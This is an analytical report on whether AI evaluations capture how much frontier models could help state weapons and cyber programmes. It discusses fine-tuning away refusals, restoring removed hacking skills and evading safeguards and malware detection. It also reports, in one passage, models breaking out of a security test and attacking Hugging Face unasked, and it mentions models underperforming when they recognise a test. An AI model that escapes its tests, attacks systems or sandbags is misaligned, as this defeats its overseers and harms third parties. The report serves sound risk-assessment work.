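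Naptime barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. Its score on a single attempt rose from 2% to only 4%, apparently because it couldn't use the tools reliably. On a harder class of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo reached 76% with twenty attempts, but this fell to 55% when the researchers removed an unintended easy solution. Adding one sentence that told Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash what it was supposed to do raised its score over twenty attempts from 26% to 72%.

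Current models use tools far better than GPT-4 Turbo did, so a new scaffold is unlikely to produce another twentyfold improvement. But published results can still understate what a model can do. In this case, a capable team at a large company badly underestimated a model, and security specialists corrected the estimate by considering how people in their field work. State hacking units also employ such specialists and have good reasons not to publish what they find.

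### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger version to be as dangerous as they could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. That last assumption excludes China, whose companies were already training models of this class.

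The researchers trained one version to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging the model's other abilities. They then trained versions for biology and hacking. The biology training included public and in-house question sets, practice at searching the web, and laboratory procedures with mistakes inserted by another model. The hacking training used 264 puzzles from security competitions. For comparison, they used OpenAI's own closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

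The training raised biology scores substantially, though much of the increase came from web browsing and from the model no longer refusing questions. The retrained model beat the human expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats, but fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it was roughly level with o3. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, often by a small margin.

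Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it had hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need about 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. They thought that this might be feasible for a well-resourced actor searching source code in private, but that so many attempts on a live network would risk discovery. In biology, taking the most common answer from many copies of the model did not improve results. Extra attempts help little there without another way to tell which answer is right.

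According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, the level that OpenAI's safety policy associates with a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. In biology, that level is about helping novices make known threats. The study therefore assumed an adversary with considerable resources but judged the outcome mainly by what a beginner would need. It did not test whether the model could help scientists at a state laboratory with problems they found difficult.

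The researchers list several other gaps. Their data sets were small and had no examples of real-world zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Their scaffolds were simple. They did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not retrain the comparison models, so they probably understated how dangerous those models could become. The study is good evidence about what a well-funded company could do to this model in 2025 with the data it had, but much weaker evidence about what a government could do with other data.

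### Data that only a state holds

A government that has run a weapons program may have test results, records of failed production batches and decades of internal reports. A hacking agency may have unpublished software flaws, stolen source code and logs of earlier operations. Records of failures may be especially useful for troubleshooting, because scientific journals rarely publish them.

The effect of such data depends on whether training on it brings out abilities the model already has or teaches it new ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. OpenAI's biology training seems to have mainly brought out existing abilities. Training on records from a real weapons program could teach more new ones, although no public experiment has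 tested this.

In the gpt-oss study, gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's original training and had not done so for o4-mini. This suggests that extra data might matter less than it seems in general biology, where thousands of sources repeat the same facts and a model can lose half of those sources and still learn most of the content. The result doesn't carry over to secret weapons records, because they have no such duplicates.

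A test team can't make up for a lack of access to state secrets by training a model more. Fine-tuning makes good answers more likely by giving the model tasks with either good answers or scores for its own answers. Someone has to supply those answers or the scoring. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write, "We can't train on examples we don't have." They were writing about dangers that no human has yet discovered, but a team without access to state secrets lacks examples too.

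Invented examples can only partly replace real ones. OpenAI could create exercises from laboratory procedures because it had the original versions and knew which mistakes it had added. A team that invented a problem meant to resemble one in a secret weapons program could not tell whether real programs face it or whether the team's answer was correct.

The shortage of training examples is less severe in hacking. Software can score an attempt automatically, so a team with a copy of the target program can generate its own examples by letting a model look for flaws in it. In biology and nuclear physics, scoring an attempt usually requires an experiment. States trying to build something nobody has built before also have no records of it to train on.

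A program can also use secret data without retraining a model, by giving it the documents to read. This method needs almost no expertise in machine learning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says that the Chinese company's latest open-weight model can take in a million tokens at once, the length of several thick books. If a model runs on its developer's servers, however, the developer would receive the documents, and few governments would send weapons records to a foreign company.

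### Access to the weights

A state program that has a model's weights can make as many attempts as it likes on its own isolated computers, and the developer has no account to close. Zhang points out that it can also train away the model's refusals in secret.

Test teams also lose an advantage they often rely on when attackers have the model's weights. Developers can test helpful-only models and fine-tuned versions that ordinary customers never see, so a test may reveal more than a customer could get out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that if the weights are public or stolen, attackers are in essentially the same position as evaluators. They add that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a nation state.

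A state can download an open-weight model or steal the weights of a closed one. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed in 2024 that determined states could steal the weights of leading models, and others who thought this might already have happened. Security at AI companies may have changed since.

Theft mostly saves time. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, quotes AISI's finding that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap was somewhat wider on longer tasks in simulated networks. A few months could matter a great deal to a hacking unit racing against defenders who are using newer models, but would matter much less to a weapons program that expects to take ten years.

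Anyone may download the weights of Kimi K3, the model on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, but a government or a large company can do much more with them than a hobbyist. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights, also called parameters. Running a model of that size takes data-centre equipment, and retraining it takes considerably more.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. During training, the company had tried to make the model worse at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot had seen this ability grow with more training and traced the growth to security-related material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. Moonshot removed both from the training of the public version and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

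Moonshot then tested how well the model could turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the public version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The public model failed twice as often as the unrestricted one, 19% of the time against 9.5%, but it was still far better than its predecessor. Most of the improvement since K3 remained after the removal, presumably because someone who is very good at programming is already close to being good at hacking, and the same seems to be true of models.

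An actor with its own security data could try to restore the missing 9.5 points. The unrestricted version reached the higher score, so the model's design can support it. Moonshot hasn't said exactly what it removed, but much of the writing on software security is public, and even a group with moderate resources could collect a good deal of it. It is unknown whether fine-tuning the finished model on this material would work as well as including it in training from the start.

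More attempts may make retraining unnecessary. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a success rate of 81% within three attempts would imply about 43% on each attempt. The success rate within five attempts would then be about 94%, which is higher than the unrestricted model's rate within three. Real tasks differ in difficulty and some failures will repeat, so the true gain would be smaller. But an attacker working on a private copy of the software can make many more than five attempts.

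A state hacking agency might score above 90.5% on tasks of this kind, or improve at tasks Moonshot didn't test. The test gave the model the source code and a hint about a flaw that others had already found. An agency's private collection of undisclosed flaws could help train a model to find new ones. Moonshot never had that material, so it could not have removed it or measured its effect.

The weak result of the 2025 gpt-oss study is a poor guide to what specialist data can do for a strong model in 2026. Training on 264 hacking puzzles hardly changed gpt-oss's scores, but that model was failing at basics such as managing its time. K3.1 Pro is much better at long tasks, and Moonshot's own comparison shows that security data made a measurable difference to it.

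Moonshot defends the release on the grounds that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months, and that defenders need good open models too. This is reasonable if the worry is what the public can newly do. But a state can retrain K3.1 Pro on its own files, which it could not have done with those closed models without stealing them first.

### Whether stronger models need less elicitation

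Barnett and Thiergart suggest that future models, with more training on long tasks, may depend less on scaffolds and special tools, though they call this prediction very uncertain. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) set out to test a similar hypothesis, that the choice of scaffold matters less for leading models than for middling ones. If scaffolds do come to matter less, a state's private work on elicitation may add less over time, and an ordinary test may come closer to what a state could achieve.

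*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Stronger AI models built scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, and all 72 runs beat its score without a scaffold. But the paper concludes that the room for improvement shrinks as the target model gets stronger, and that a scaffold can disrupt what a strong model already does correctly. The experiment weakens the states' advantage in another way, because if a model can build a good scaffold, a small group no longer needs a team of engineers to do it.

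Some of the shrinkage comes from the tests themselves. A model that already scores 95% can gain only five more points, however much its operators improve the scaffold. The same improvements might help much more on a harder task that the test leaves out, and a state program is likely to be working on hard tasks.

However, AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger computing budget than older ones did. For models released over the past year, the length of hacking task they could handle grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A test that keeps the same small budget from year to year will therefore miss more of what the latest models can do, even if clever prompts are no longer needed.

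So elicitation is probably getting easier where it depends on prompts and scaffolds, but not where it depends on computing power. Test teams can buy more computing power, up to a point. The effect of private data is harder to judge. A stronger model may be able to work out some of what a state's secret records contain, which would make the records less valuable, but it may also be better at learning from them. Only a test with the records could show which effect is larger.

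## How much AI adds to a program that already has experts

A state program can get more out of a model than a test team can, but how much the program gains is unclear because its scientists might have reached the same result without the model, only later or at greater cost. Specialists disagree about who benefits most. Some expect advanced programs to gain little because they already have the skills. Others expect them to gain the most because they can act on a model's output. A third group expects the largest gains in states that lack only a few of the things they need.

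### Three views of what states gain

Established programs have already solved many of the problems that a model could help with. A country with tested nuclear warheads gains nothing from an explanation of how warheads work. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation in January 2026, Bajema and Zarka (2025) see limited use for AI in advanced nuclear states that have already optimised their designs. They add that a government would compare AI with its existing methods before paying for it, and might find those methods good enough. The remaining obstacle is often the need for rare material or a special facility, which a model cannot supply.

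Large organisations can also be slow to use new tools. Bajema and Zarka point out that AI specialists and weapons scientists rarely work in the same team or even the same institution. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, cite Montgomery's similar argument that states may struggle to fit emerging technologies into nuclear programs, but they doubt that this applies to AI. Commercial models are so widely available that most governments probably already have people who know how to use them, much as Ukraine's military drone operations grew out of its drone-racing community.

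People who think advanced states gain most from AI argue that these states are best able to act on a model's answers. Many of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed said that anyone who needs AI for basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice. A state laboratory can test a model's suggestions and train models on its own secret data. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) similarly concludes that only highly capable states have the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also warns that frontier models could accelerate state biological and chemical weapons programs.

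AI could add to a state program even if the program already has skilled people. Even a large program has a limited number of first-rate experts, and they can't work on everything at once. A model that does work they could have done themselves frees them for harder problems. It might also help with something none of them knows how to do, such as designing a new agent, where they can't fall back on old methods.

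AI could matter to moderately resourced states because one missing piece can make the rest of a weapons program useless. For biological and chemical weapons, Bajema and Zarka find that AI gives the greatest advantage to mid-level actors, such as scientists who know their field but not how to turn a substance into a weapon. For nuclear weapons, they expect that AI could help newcomers more than established powers. Allison and Herzog argue that states so far deterred by the complexity of building a bomb may come to see it as feasible. They count about ten technologically advanced states that know the whole process of making nuclear fuel and have chosen not to build weapons.

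Some of those ten may be rich, so "moderately resourced" is not quite the right description. How much a model helps depends on what the state lacks. It may make up for much of a shortage of programmers or experienced designers, but it can at best advise a state without enriched uranium on how to get some. A state that lacks hands-on experience gains a lot only if models can replace some of that experience, which is the subject of the tacit knowledge dispute.

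### What the expert survey found

The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded Bajema and Zarka's study, which they based on a survey, interviews and a workshop. The survey had about 150 questions covering every stage from research to delivery, and experts answered only those in their own field. Between 20 and 42 people answered each core question on nuclear weapons, between 29 and 53 on biological weapons, and between 17 and 34 on chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

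Respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They expected it to help people who already have expertise and resources more than it helps beginners. They expected automation to help greatly in scaling up biological production, especially for well-resourced programs, and expected smaller gains in making nuclear components. They expected AI to help soonest with planning operations and spreading disinformation, neither of which requires making a better weapon.

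The survey is useful evidence of what specialists believe, but it did not test any models. The published study usually reports only that "most" respondents agreed, without percentages, so a reader can't tell a narrow majority from near unanimity. The researchers sought out people who advise governments, and some of these people may know relevant secrets, which would make their opinions more valuable but also impossible to check. They answered by September 2025, before the models that led Anthropic and others to tighten their biology safeguards in 2026.

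Different parts of the study support each of the three views of state uplift. It concludes that states with strong expertise gain most, that mid-level actors gain most in biology and chemistry, and that advanced nuclear states have little use for AI in design. These conclusions differ partly because the weapons differ, and partly because the study has no single measure of gain. Changing the measure can reverse the ranking of who gains most.

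### The ranking depends on the measure

In a hypothetical example, an AI model raises a novice's chance of completing a harmful project from 0.1% to 1%, a moderately resourced state's from 20% to 35%, and a leading state's from 60% to 70%.

| Actor | Without the model | With the model | Chance multiplied by | Points gained | Reduction in chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 1% |
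| Moderately resourced state | 20% | 35% | 1.75 | 15 | 19% |
| Leading state | 60% | 70% | 1.17 | 10 | 25% |

As in the earlier example of a novice and a state laboratory, the novice gains most when the gain is measured as a multiple, and a state, here the moderately resourced one, gains most in percentage points. The leading state has the largest proportional drop in its chance of failure, which falls by a quarter, from 40% to 30%. The model and the actors are the same in every column.

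The number of actors also matters. If 1,000 such novices tried, the model would raise the expected number of successes from one to ten. If five leading states tried, the expected number would rise from 3 to 3.5. An official who wants to prevent as many attacks as possible would worry about novices. One who fears a weapon that could kill millions might still worry more about states, because they can make more of it and deliver it better.

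Real results can mislead in the same way. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 1% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with the model would be about 4.5%, and if half had succeeded, it would be about 82%. An odds ratio measured in novices is therefore a poor guide to how many percentage points trained scientists would gain, even if their odds ratio were the same.

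Official assessments also mix measures of improvement with measures of final capability. In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* graded how much AI would help three groups at each stage of an attack over the next two years. For phishing and other deception, less-skilled hackers got the top grade, "significant uplift (from low base)", one step above the most capable states. For moving through a network after breaking in, the less-skilled group got no uplift and the most capable states got a little. The middle group, which included capable states and organised criminals, did not outscore the leading states at any stage. NCSC still judged that leading states were best placed to use AI in advanced operations. The words "from low base" show that the grades measure improvement, while "best placed" refers to final capability.

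For a program that is likely to succeed anyway, the time a model saves may be a better measure of its contribution than the probability of success it adds. Suppose a state is certain to finish a project in six years, and a model cuts this to four. The model doesn't change the chance of eventual success, but it raises the chance of success within five years from zero to one. Saving two years could be decisive in a war, but it could be almost irrelevant to a government building up its arsenal for the 2050s.

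Savings in money and staff matter most to programs that have little of either. Saving $50 million may hardly matter to a rich state but might let a poor one start a second project. A program that needs five programmers instead of twenty saves on salaries and has fifteen fewer people who could defect or talk. This helps with secrecy, which is worth measuring separately from cost. However, using a commercial model gives its developer a record of the program's work, so AI can also make a program easier to detect.

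### What AI can't speed up

How much time a program saves depends on how much of its work AI can speed up. Let f be the share of the program's original time that goes on such work, and s the number of times faster the work becomes. The rest of the program, 1 − f, takes as long as before, while the accelerated part shrinks to f/s. The whole program then runs faster by a factor of:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

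Engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster processor speeds up a computer. The table applies it to a program that would take ten years without AI. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured f or s for a real weapons program.

| Share of work AI speeds up (f) | Overall speed-up with s = 10 | Ten years becomes | Overall speed-up if that work took no time at all |
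|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 7.3 years | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 5.5 years | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | 2.8 years | 5 times |

With f = 0.3, a model that does its part of the work ten times faster delivers nearly all the benefit available from speeding up that part. Better AI would barely shorten the program further unless it also sped up the other 70% of the work. With f = 0.8, a faster model could still shorten the program considerably.

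Cyber operations probably have a high f, because almost everything happens on computers. In May 2025, NCSC thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Events have since gone against that forecast. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a security test, found a previously unknown software flaw and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. Some delays remain, since an espionage team may still have to wait for an official to open a message, or recruit someone inside a building that has no internet connection.

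Biology probably lies in between. Researchers recently used AI to design thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. According to CSIS, they made and tested nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses, a success rate of about 5%. A faster model could have produced more designs, but the researchers would still have had to build and test them. A state with many laboratories would finish that work sooner.

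Nuclear programs probably have the lowest f. Bajema and Zarka regard producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible, as the fundamental obstacle. A model may help design or maintain the equipment, but the program must still build and run the plant. An established nuclear power that already has the material could have a much higher f for a new warhead design than a newcomer would.

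Even so, a nuclear program could save more calendar time than a hacking unit. In the illustrative figures, a ten-year nuclear program with f = 0.3 saves 2.7 years, while a six-month cyber operation with f = 0.8 saves just over four months. The nuclear program saves about seven times as much time, even though the cyber operation has the larger speed-up.

The formula leaves out two things that matter in practice. First, it assumes that the steps happen one after another. If scientists design a weapon while a plant produces the material, and the plant takes longer, faster design work saves no time. Second, it treats the physical work as fixed, although good advice may reduce the number of failed experiments. Suppose that f is 0.3 and s is 10, but the model's advice also cuts the other 70% of the work by a third. The program then runs about twice as fast, compared with 1.4 times as fast if AI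 did its own share instantly and the other work stayed the same. The Stepnogorsk plant spent years getting its process to work, which suggests that fewer failures could save a lot of time. Only an organisation with a working laboratory can get that benefit, which is probably the best argument that capable states gain most in biology.

### Whether AI makes nuclear programs easier to hide

A government that could build a nuclear weapon may hold back because others would find out and respond with sanctions or bombing. AI could change that decision by making the work easier to conceal, even if the government already has the expertise it needs. Inspectors and intelligence agencies look mainly for fissile material production, because enrichment and reprocessing need large sites or give off detectable traces. Final assembly can happen in a small laboratory. If AI-guided manufacturing made the earlier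 stages smaller too, inspectors and intelligence agencies would have less to detect.

Allison and Herzog model this as a race. One index, P, stands for technology that helps a state build a bomb and hide the work, and another, D, for the technology of detection. P starts at 20 and D at 50, which reflects the authors' view that detection is well ahead today. The chance of detecting a secret program depends on the difference:

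Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The 0.1 sets a minimum chance of detection, because a spy or an accident can always expose a program. With these settings, the chance of detection is 89% when detection leads by five points, 55% when the two are level, and 21% when the proliferators lead by five. Because the chance falls sharply as P overtakes D, the results depend heavily on when that happens.

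P rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits. D rises by five points in year three and four points in year seven, because governments tend to improve detection in bursts after a crisis. The assumed rate at which states begin secret attempts is 0.05 a year, which could mean ten capable states with a 0.5% chance each.

| Scenario | Initial doubling time of P | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one |
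|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | 0.17 | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 23% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 33% |

Larger and earlier improvements in detection cut the risk almost to zero in the slowest scenario and roughly halve it in the middle one, but lower it only from 33% to 32% in the fastest one. Allison and Herzog also model attempts becoming more frequent as hiding gets easier, up to four times the original rate. In the fastest scenario, the chance of at least one undetected attempt then rises to 76% without the detection improvements and 59% with them.

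The model's limits explain part of this pattern. It assumes 0.05 attempts a year, or an average of half an attempt per decade. Since at least 10% of attempts are detected, the expected number of undetected attempts per decade can't exceed 0.45, and the fastest scenario already reaches 0.40. Further speedup from AI therefore adds little unless it leads more states to try. So the most alarming figure, 76%, comes mainly from an assumption about how governments would react, for which there is little historical evidence.

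Allison and Herzog say they did not build the model to make predictions. They took their growth rates from areas such as 3D printing, computer chips and the pace of AI progress, none of which measures how well a state can hide an enrichment plant, so the percentages deserve little weight. Their more useful contribution is to treat concealment as a form of uplift, which again changes who gains. An openly nuclear-armed state doesn't need to hide that it has the bomb, so help with concealment is worth much more to a newcomer. Even a leading power has reason to hide a biological weapons program, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons.

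### State-linked use in Anthropic's threat report

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, is the most detailed public account of how such actors use a commercial model. It covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. Except for one case of another company copying a model's abilities, the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos models. They may therefore understate what the best models would add.

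In hacking, the clearest gain was speed. The operator whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard had AI agents check whether security products detected the group's malware. If they did, other agents changed and rebuilt it until it went undetected. A person stepped in mainly to improve the process. Defenders used to slow such groups by publishing ways to recognise their tools, but Anthropic thinks a capable attacker can now respond faster than defenders can issue new detections.

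Anthropic also describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations. Two of them were undergraduates. Their AI agents looked for software flaws around the clock, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, but Anthropic does not identify an agency behind the group. All of its hands-on intrusions were against targets in China. The group may have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it, or practising for a career in it.

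These cases fit more than one view of who benefits from AI. An established Russian espionage operation became faster, which suggests that experts benefit. But Anthropic reports that a lone French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, and it concludes that intent now separates states from other attackers more than sophistication does. The number of successful break-ins supports that conclusion better than the choice of victims does, since the activist targeted political parties and media organisations, while the Russian operator targeted defence ministries and makers of military drones.

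The weapons cases show more clearly what a program might lack. A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a third family of missiles. It used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software, running several copies of the model at once with separate jobs in research, programming and review. Anthropic does not name the group, but in the New York Times report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz infers from the context that it was the Iran-backed Houthi movement.

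The cell test-fired a rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever put a working weapon into service. The case fits the argument about moderately resourced actors well, because the group had rockets and a place to fire them but seems to have been short of programmers. It also shows that supplying what a group lacks may help little if something else goes wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that worked without Claude, so at least some of the benefit probably outlasted its access.

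A researcher in China used Claude to build about 16 software modules for electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radar and communications. The software ranked air defence targets and planned the order in which to suppress them. The researcher produced 12 versions and, partway through, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Account data and content linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences. China has plenty of programmers and electronic warfare specialists, so the gain was probably in time and labour. Anthropic cautions that its count of the weapons systems mentioned reflects the researcher's interests and does not measure what the software could do.

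Much of the observed help was with paperwork. Another user in China produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval weapons system and had Claude criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer would. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and write to them. State programs spend a lot of time on proposals, tenders and reviews, and this work is easy to overlook when AI is compared with scientists. A faster proposal can save as much time as a better design if the project is waiting for approval.

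### The five biology cases

Anthropic's biology cases are harder to interpret because the same experiments can be used for medicine or weapons. The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and some of the biological details.

- A grant application proposed work that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests, and the platform the researchers used later sent such requests to other companies' models.
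- A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help limited and mainly clerical.
- A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5 write a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, including the hypothesis and the design of the experiments. The stated aim was to weaken the virus.
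- A researcher in a state-supported program built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them. The stated purpose was to find painkillers and other medicines.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research program and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic says it is not claiming that any of these scientists meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". But Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the findings before publication, described the cases as state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models. The published evidence shows only state-supported research with possible military uses, and people who hid who they were or what they were working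 on. They had an innocent reason to hide, since Anthropic does not offer its service in the regions where many of them work.

Scientists in a weapons program may not know what their research is for. Anthropic points out that most of Biopreparat's researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. So neither a sincere statement of peaceful intent nor the lack of one would show whether a weapons program exists. In a separate 30-day check of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

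The cases are strong evidence of demand for the models. The people behind the chikungunya platform regained access within days of a ban and built software to work around refusals, which they probably wouldn't have done if their customers had no use for the models. The cases also show that the models helped somewhat, since Claude wrote working software and whole documents. But demand is a poor guide to the size of the benefit. A subscription costs very little compared with a scientist's salary, so a program might go to some trouble for a tool that saves each employee an hour a week.

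Measuring uplift requires knowing what the same people would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic can see that Opus 5 wrote the poxvirus application in an hour, but not how long the applicant would have needed alone, whether the application won funding, or whether the experiments worked. Without Claude, the Yemen cell might have found another model or hired a programmer. Anthropic presents the biology cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models, and "not of the imminence of biological threats" that Claude is making worse.

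The sample also leaves out the programs that would matter most, because a careful weapons laboratory would more likely run an open-weight model on its own computers, where Anthropic could not observe it. The Chinese electronic warfare researcher was already running a self-hosted model on an internal network alongside Claude, and Anthropic could describe that part of the work only because the researcher had connected that model to Claude.

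## What a bounded test can and cannot show about state use

Threat reports miss the programs that hide best, so developers and governments rely mainly on tests to judge whether a model could help a state. A test has a negative result if the model does not show the dangerous ability that the test team was looking for. The argument against treating such a result as reassurance about states runs as follows:

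1. A negative result rules out misuse by a threat actor only if the test team is at least as good at elicitation as that actor.
2. States have resources for elicitation that test teams lack.
3. Those resources can turn a failure into a success.
4. A negative result therefore does not rule out use by a state.

Barnett and Thiergart made most of this argument in 2024. When a model completes a task, the test sets a lower bound on its abilities, but no test sets an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to check that they have found everything a model can do. A model that fails a task may also succeed after further training or when used in a new way.

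For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart require a test team to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, rather than everything the model could ever do. When the attacker is a state, test teams don't know how good they need to be, because the most a state can do is classified and public information supports only limited guesses.

Few people dispute that tests give only lower bounds. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) calls this a commonplace. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". People disagree much more about how much weight to give a negative result that falls short of proof.

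### Whether test teams have to match the actor

At least one developer has adopted a rule similar to the first premise. Under its safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), resources for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat models. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this point and wanted more detail on the resources it assumes those actors have.

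A test team could still learn something useful even if a state is better at elicitation. If a model falls far short of a dangerous level, a state's improvements might not be enough to make it dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The paper's template rests on the claim that a model isn't capable enough to add much to the danger from cyberattacks.

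They concede that a state may have a private database of software flaws, which would weaken the evidence from a test team's own fine-tuning. They therefore recommend setting thresholds conservatively, so that a model below them would still not be dangerous after a state had improved it. They also recommend testing the easiest routes to harm, since a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

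Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, and a state can raise a test team's score by at most 20 points. Any score below 60 would then be reassuring. But nobody knows how many points a state could add. Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one class of tasks by 66 points, and if a state could add that much, only scores below 14 would be reassuring.

The approach also reveals less about leading models, because they now rarely fail the tests. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its main set of hacking tests, even with a small token budget. The approach still works for weaker models, which fail easy tasks often enough for the failures to be informative.

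The first premise is therefore slightly too strong. A test team can be worse at elicitation than a state, as long as the difference is smaller than the amount by which the model falls short of dangerous capability. Evaluators can learn about that difference by raising the computing budget. If a model's score is still climbing when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, the remaining failures are better evidence of the model's limits. AISI is trying to define the smallest budget that is enough for each test. But a score that levels off with one scaffold and public data might climb again with a better scaffold or secret data.

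The premise is too weak in another respect, because someone also has to judge the model's answers. Mahran proves, for a simplified model of testing, that an evaluator can certify only distinctions it can perceive. Working harder on the model being tested doesn't change this. A test team without weapons data might give the same grade to a workable design and to one with a fatal flaw, while a weapons laboratory could tell them apart.

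Mahran also proves that no behavioural test can expose a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one. This is less of a problem for judging misuse, since a state also has to get the ability out of the model before it can use it. But it would matter a great deal if the model did badly only when it recognised a test.

### The advantages of test teams

The second premise leaves out the advantages that test teams have. A developer has helpful-only models, fine-tuning, early access and records of how it trained the model. A state agency with an ordinary account lacks most of these, and the developer may close the account if it notices what the agency is doing.

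Theft and open release cancel these advantages to different degrees:

| Advantage | If a state steals the weights | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Lost, because the state can train away refusals | Lost for the same reason |
| Fine-tuning | Lost, if the state has the computing power | Lost, if the state has the computing power |
| Early access | Lost, if the theft comes before release | Ends on the day of release |
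| Knowledge of how the model was made | Mostly kept, unless the thieves also take the training records | Kept, except for what the developer publishes |

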